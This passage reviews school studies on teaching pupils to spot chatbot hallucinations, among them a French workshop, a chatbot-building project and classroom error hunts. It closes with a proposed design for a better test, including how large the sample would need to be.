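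GPT-4o marked the pupils' final answers, after the researchers had compared its marks with people's on about a tenth of them. The workshop group averaged 11.4 out of 20 and the other group 10.3. This gap is small, equivalent to two in every three workshop pupils improving one of their six answers from wrong to partly right. A randomly chosen workshop pupil would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

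Follow-up questions were associated with better answers only in the workshop group. In that group, pupils who accepted an underspecified suggestion and then asked a follow-up scored about 5 points out of 20 higher than those who did not. The workshop pupils may have learned to ask better follow-ups, but the researchers did not analyse how the questions were worded. The pupils who asked may also have been more diligent.

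Questionnaires would have missed most of this. The pupils rated their attitudes to AI and their habits of planning and monitoring their learning. Neither score was related to their marks (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04), and neither reliably predicted how they used the chatbot. The workshop pupils' answers about AI had hardly changed when they were surveyed again afterwards, so a school that judged the workshop by this survey alone would probably have concluded that it achieved very little.

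### Timetables, absences and outside sources

The class timetable determined which pupils took the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Their attitudes to AI were similar beforehand, but Clerc and colleagues had no measure of the pupils' ability in science. One strong class could account for a difference of about one point out of 20. It is less likely to explain why follow-up questions were twice as common, although some classes may have been more used to asking questions.

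Absences may have made the workshop look better than it was. The study took place near the end of the school year, and about a quarter of the pupils who had attended the workshop (27) missed the test. Workshop pupils had to be present on both days to be included in the results, while untrained pupils had to be present only once, and pupils who attend regularly may be more conscientious. The researchers excluded another 19 pupils who had not finished all six problems.

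The results also come from one school, from work that did not count towards a grade, and from a test only two days after the workshop. Pupils might have forgotten the habits by the next term, or strengthened them by using them for homework.

The workshop taught pupils internal checks, such as asking whether an answer was plausible and consistent. It did not train them to check facts against outside sources, and the test did not measure that kind of checking. During the test, pupils had two browser tabs open, one for the chatbot and one for the questionnaire.

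This matters because an incomplete answer is easier to notice than a false one. A pupil who rereads the problem can see that a general list of causes does not explain the yellow bean plant. But suppose the chatbot replied that leaves turn yellow in the dark because the roots take in too much iron. That answer is wrong, but it is specific and addresses the problem, so a pupil who had never studied chlorophyll might find it plausible. A follow-up question might only produce more false detail. The French results don't show whether the workshop would have helped such a pupil.

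### Building a chatbot and testing it

Some researchers have tried to teach pupils about hallucinations by having them build chatbots and test the chatbots for errors. Ozturk and colleagues ran six hours of workshops for 24 pupils aged 10 to 13, and seven and a half hours for 15 pupils aged 14 to 18. Another 76 primary-school children made talking versions of toy characters but did not complete the study's surveys.

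The older two groups learned how generative AI works and how to detect hallucinations. Each pupil wrote a chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, then asked it questions and looked for factual errors. Pupils tested one another's chatbots, noted any hallucinations on a form, and used the comments they received to revise their own. To help with checking, the software had one button that sent an answer to a second model, which reviewed each claim, and another that put the same question to two models side by side.

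Before and after the sessions, pupils rated statements such as "I know how to check if a chatbot's answer is true" and "AI chatbots can sound right even when they are wrong". The averages seem to be on a scale where 0 means "not sure", 1 means "agree" and 2 means "strongly agree". For the statements about hallucination, the average rose from 0.81 to 1.35 among the younger pupils and from 1.04 to 1.65 among the older ones. On that scale, both groups went from roughly agreeing to about midway between agreeing and strongly agreeing.

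These are large increases in what pupils believed about themselves, but there was no comparison group, and pupils who have just spent hours on a topic will naturally feel that they know more about it. The French pupils' questionnaires covered attitudes and study habits, so they do not directly test these statements. But the French pupils' answers were not linked to their performance, which is a reason to want evidence of what pupils can do.

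One pupil may have drawn the wrong lesson from the planted errors, which stopped once a chatbot's instructions were good enough. After their chatbot had hallucinated a lot, the pupil added the rule "always double-check information before telling it to the user". The pupil said this "helped a lot" and pointed to the chatbot's displayed reasoning, which included a reminder to double-check.

The errors may well have become rarer, because the new rule could have improved the instructions enough to stop errors from being planted. But an ordinary chatbot can write that it has double-checked a statement that is still false.

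Pupils did not always use what they had learned. Some who understood hallucinations still designed chatbots to sound very confident. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that telling children AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them verify its answers.

*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a more direct checking exercise, also with younger children. Their teachers could deliberately put factual errors into the toys' replies, and the children checked the replies against a text they were reading in class. This suits beginners because the answer is in a source they already have. A secondary-school teacher could do the same with a textbook chapter, then move on to questions where pupils have to find the source themselves.

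### Looking for errors in class

Teachers were asking pupils to find ChatGPT's mistakes within months of its release. Teacher magazine's *ChatGPT lesson activity* describes one such task, "Would you lie to me?", from Steve Brophy's Year 9 technology class at Ivanhoe Grammar School in Victoria, Australia. Each pupil chose a topic they considered themselves an expert in and tried to catch ChatGPT making a mistake. They were not allowed to ask it to lie.

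One pupil asked ChatGPT for netball plays, and it moved players into parts of the court where the rules do not allow them. Another got an answer about Australian football that placed 16 clubs in Australia and 2 in Queensland, which is part of Australia. Some pupils found errors almost at once, while others found none. Brophy thought the task had made pupils more critical, but this was a teacher's untested impression of one class.

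The lesson is quick when it uses a topic pupils already know well, because they can recognise mistakes without looking anything up. However, it doesn't give them a way to catch mistakes in subjects they are just starting to learn. Pupils who find no errors may also end up trusting the chatbot more, and this will happen more often with the chatbots of late 2026. In the Greek lesson, Sivenas avoided this problem by starting with questions that ChatGPT-5 was known to get wrong.

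Bitzenbauer (2023), in *ChatGPT in physics education*, reported one of the earliest school studies, which is now mainly of historical interest. Fifty-three pupils from two German classes, in their twelfth year of school, used ChatGPT in two 45-minute lessons on quantum physics. In the first, they compared its texts about photons with what they had learned in class and looked for mistakes. In the second, they used it to write a three-question quiz for a partner and checked whether the questions were scientifically sound.

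The pupils approved of ChatGPT more after looking for its faults. Their agreement that its benefits outweigh its harms rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement that people can use it without understanding how it works fell from 3.3 to 2.7. Most had little or no experience of ChatGPT, so they may have been impressed by what it could do while learning that it needed supervision. The study had no comparison group and measured only opinions. Bitzenbauer did not expect two lessons to have a lasting effect on critical thinking.

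The lessons by Mah and the Digital Inquiry Group teach lateral reading, or checking a claim against other sources, which the French workshop left out. According to Education Week, Wineburg's team has tested such teaching against a comparison group, but using websites rather than chatbots. Neither lesson plan provides evidence that pupils accept fewer false chatbot answers afterwards.

### What pupils practised and what researchers measured

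Many evaluations do not measure the skill that pupils practised. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), for example, compared 18 pupils who received guidance on using a chatbot with 19 who did not. It analysed chat logs and exam results, which can show whether the two groups asked for help differently and whether they could program, but are less useful for finding out whether pupils checked the chatbot's answers.

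| Source | What pupils learned or practised | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Facts about ChatGPT, its errors and how to use it | Right and wrong answers accepted |
| Clerc and colleagues | Facts about chatbots, asking questions, judging answers | Suggestions accepted, follow-up questions, ratings of answers, marks |
| Ozturk and colleagues | Building chatbots and testing them for errors | Pupils' ratings of their own understanding, and the chatbots they designed |
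| Bitzenbauer | Judging texts and quiz questions on a topic already taught | Opinions of ChatGPT and AI |
| Sivenas | Looking up answers that ChatGPT got wrong | Attitudes and plans |
| *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* | Using a chatbot in a programming course | Chat logs and exam results |
| Digital Inquiry Group and Mah | Lateral reading | Lesson plans, with no results |

None of the studies in the table both trained pupils to use outside sources and counted how many false answers they then accepted. The Greek pupils practised looking up answers, but the researcher recorded only their attitudes and plans. The Estonian and French studies recorded behaviour, but the Estonian pupils only read about checking and the French pupils practised internal checks. Sivenas cites Alfarwan, who found that most studies of this kind in schools are small, short and concentrated on science and technology.

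Intentions are easier to measure than actual checking. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, ran a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults. Some saw an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, and others saw a set of images. When asked how likely they were to use ChatGPT in riskier situations, the animation group averaged 2.4 out of 5 and the images group 2.7. People who say they are unlikely to use it may still do so when they are worried, just as some of Zhou's pupils handed in unchecked answers despite their distrust.

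### What a good test needs

A good test would give every pupil the same mixture of right and wrong answers. If nearly all the answers were wrong, a pupil could do well by rejecting everything. But matching the error rate of a good chatbot would make the test too long. If one answer in 50 were wrong, a pupil would have to judge 200 answers to see four errors. Researchers might instead use 20 answers with five errors, chosen so that pupils can't find them all from memory or by rereading the question. They could give some classes fewer errors to see whether those pupils become less watchful.

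Researchers should count how often pupils reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones, so that they can measure how well pupils tell right answers from wrong ones and not just how wary they are. Pupils should also be free to give any final answer, including the chatbot's, after looking up the question. Researchers could then see whether a pupil who spotted an error managed to correct it.

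Pupils would need a textbook and access to the open web, and researchers would need to record which pages the pupils opened, because a pupil who never looked needs a different lesson from one who found the right page and misread it. Researchers should also record how long each check takes, since a pupil who spends ten minutes confirming every answer will probably stop doing so at home.

To find out what made the difference, researchers could randomly assign classes to one of two lessons of equal length. One would explain how chatbots fail, and the other would spend half the time on the same explanation and half on practice checking answers. A third group of classes would get no lesson, to show whether either lesson helped.

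The test would need many more pupils than most of these studies had. In the Estonian experiment, the share of wrong answers that pupils accepted had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 130 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 points. Assigning whole classes to each group would raise the number, because classmates tend to be alike. If the correlation between classmates were 0.05, the total would rise from about 260 pupils to 580, or about 24 classes of 25.

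Pupils should take a second test a term later, with new questions on another subject and no reminder of the lesson. One part could have a tight time limit, because pupils often skip checks when they are in a hurry.

Researchers would have to correct the false answers after the first test so that pupils did not keep believing them. But the correction would also teach pupils that the chatbot makes mistakes. Every group should therefore get the same correction, or the second test would measure the effect of the correction as well as the lesson.
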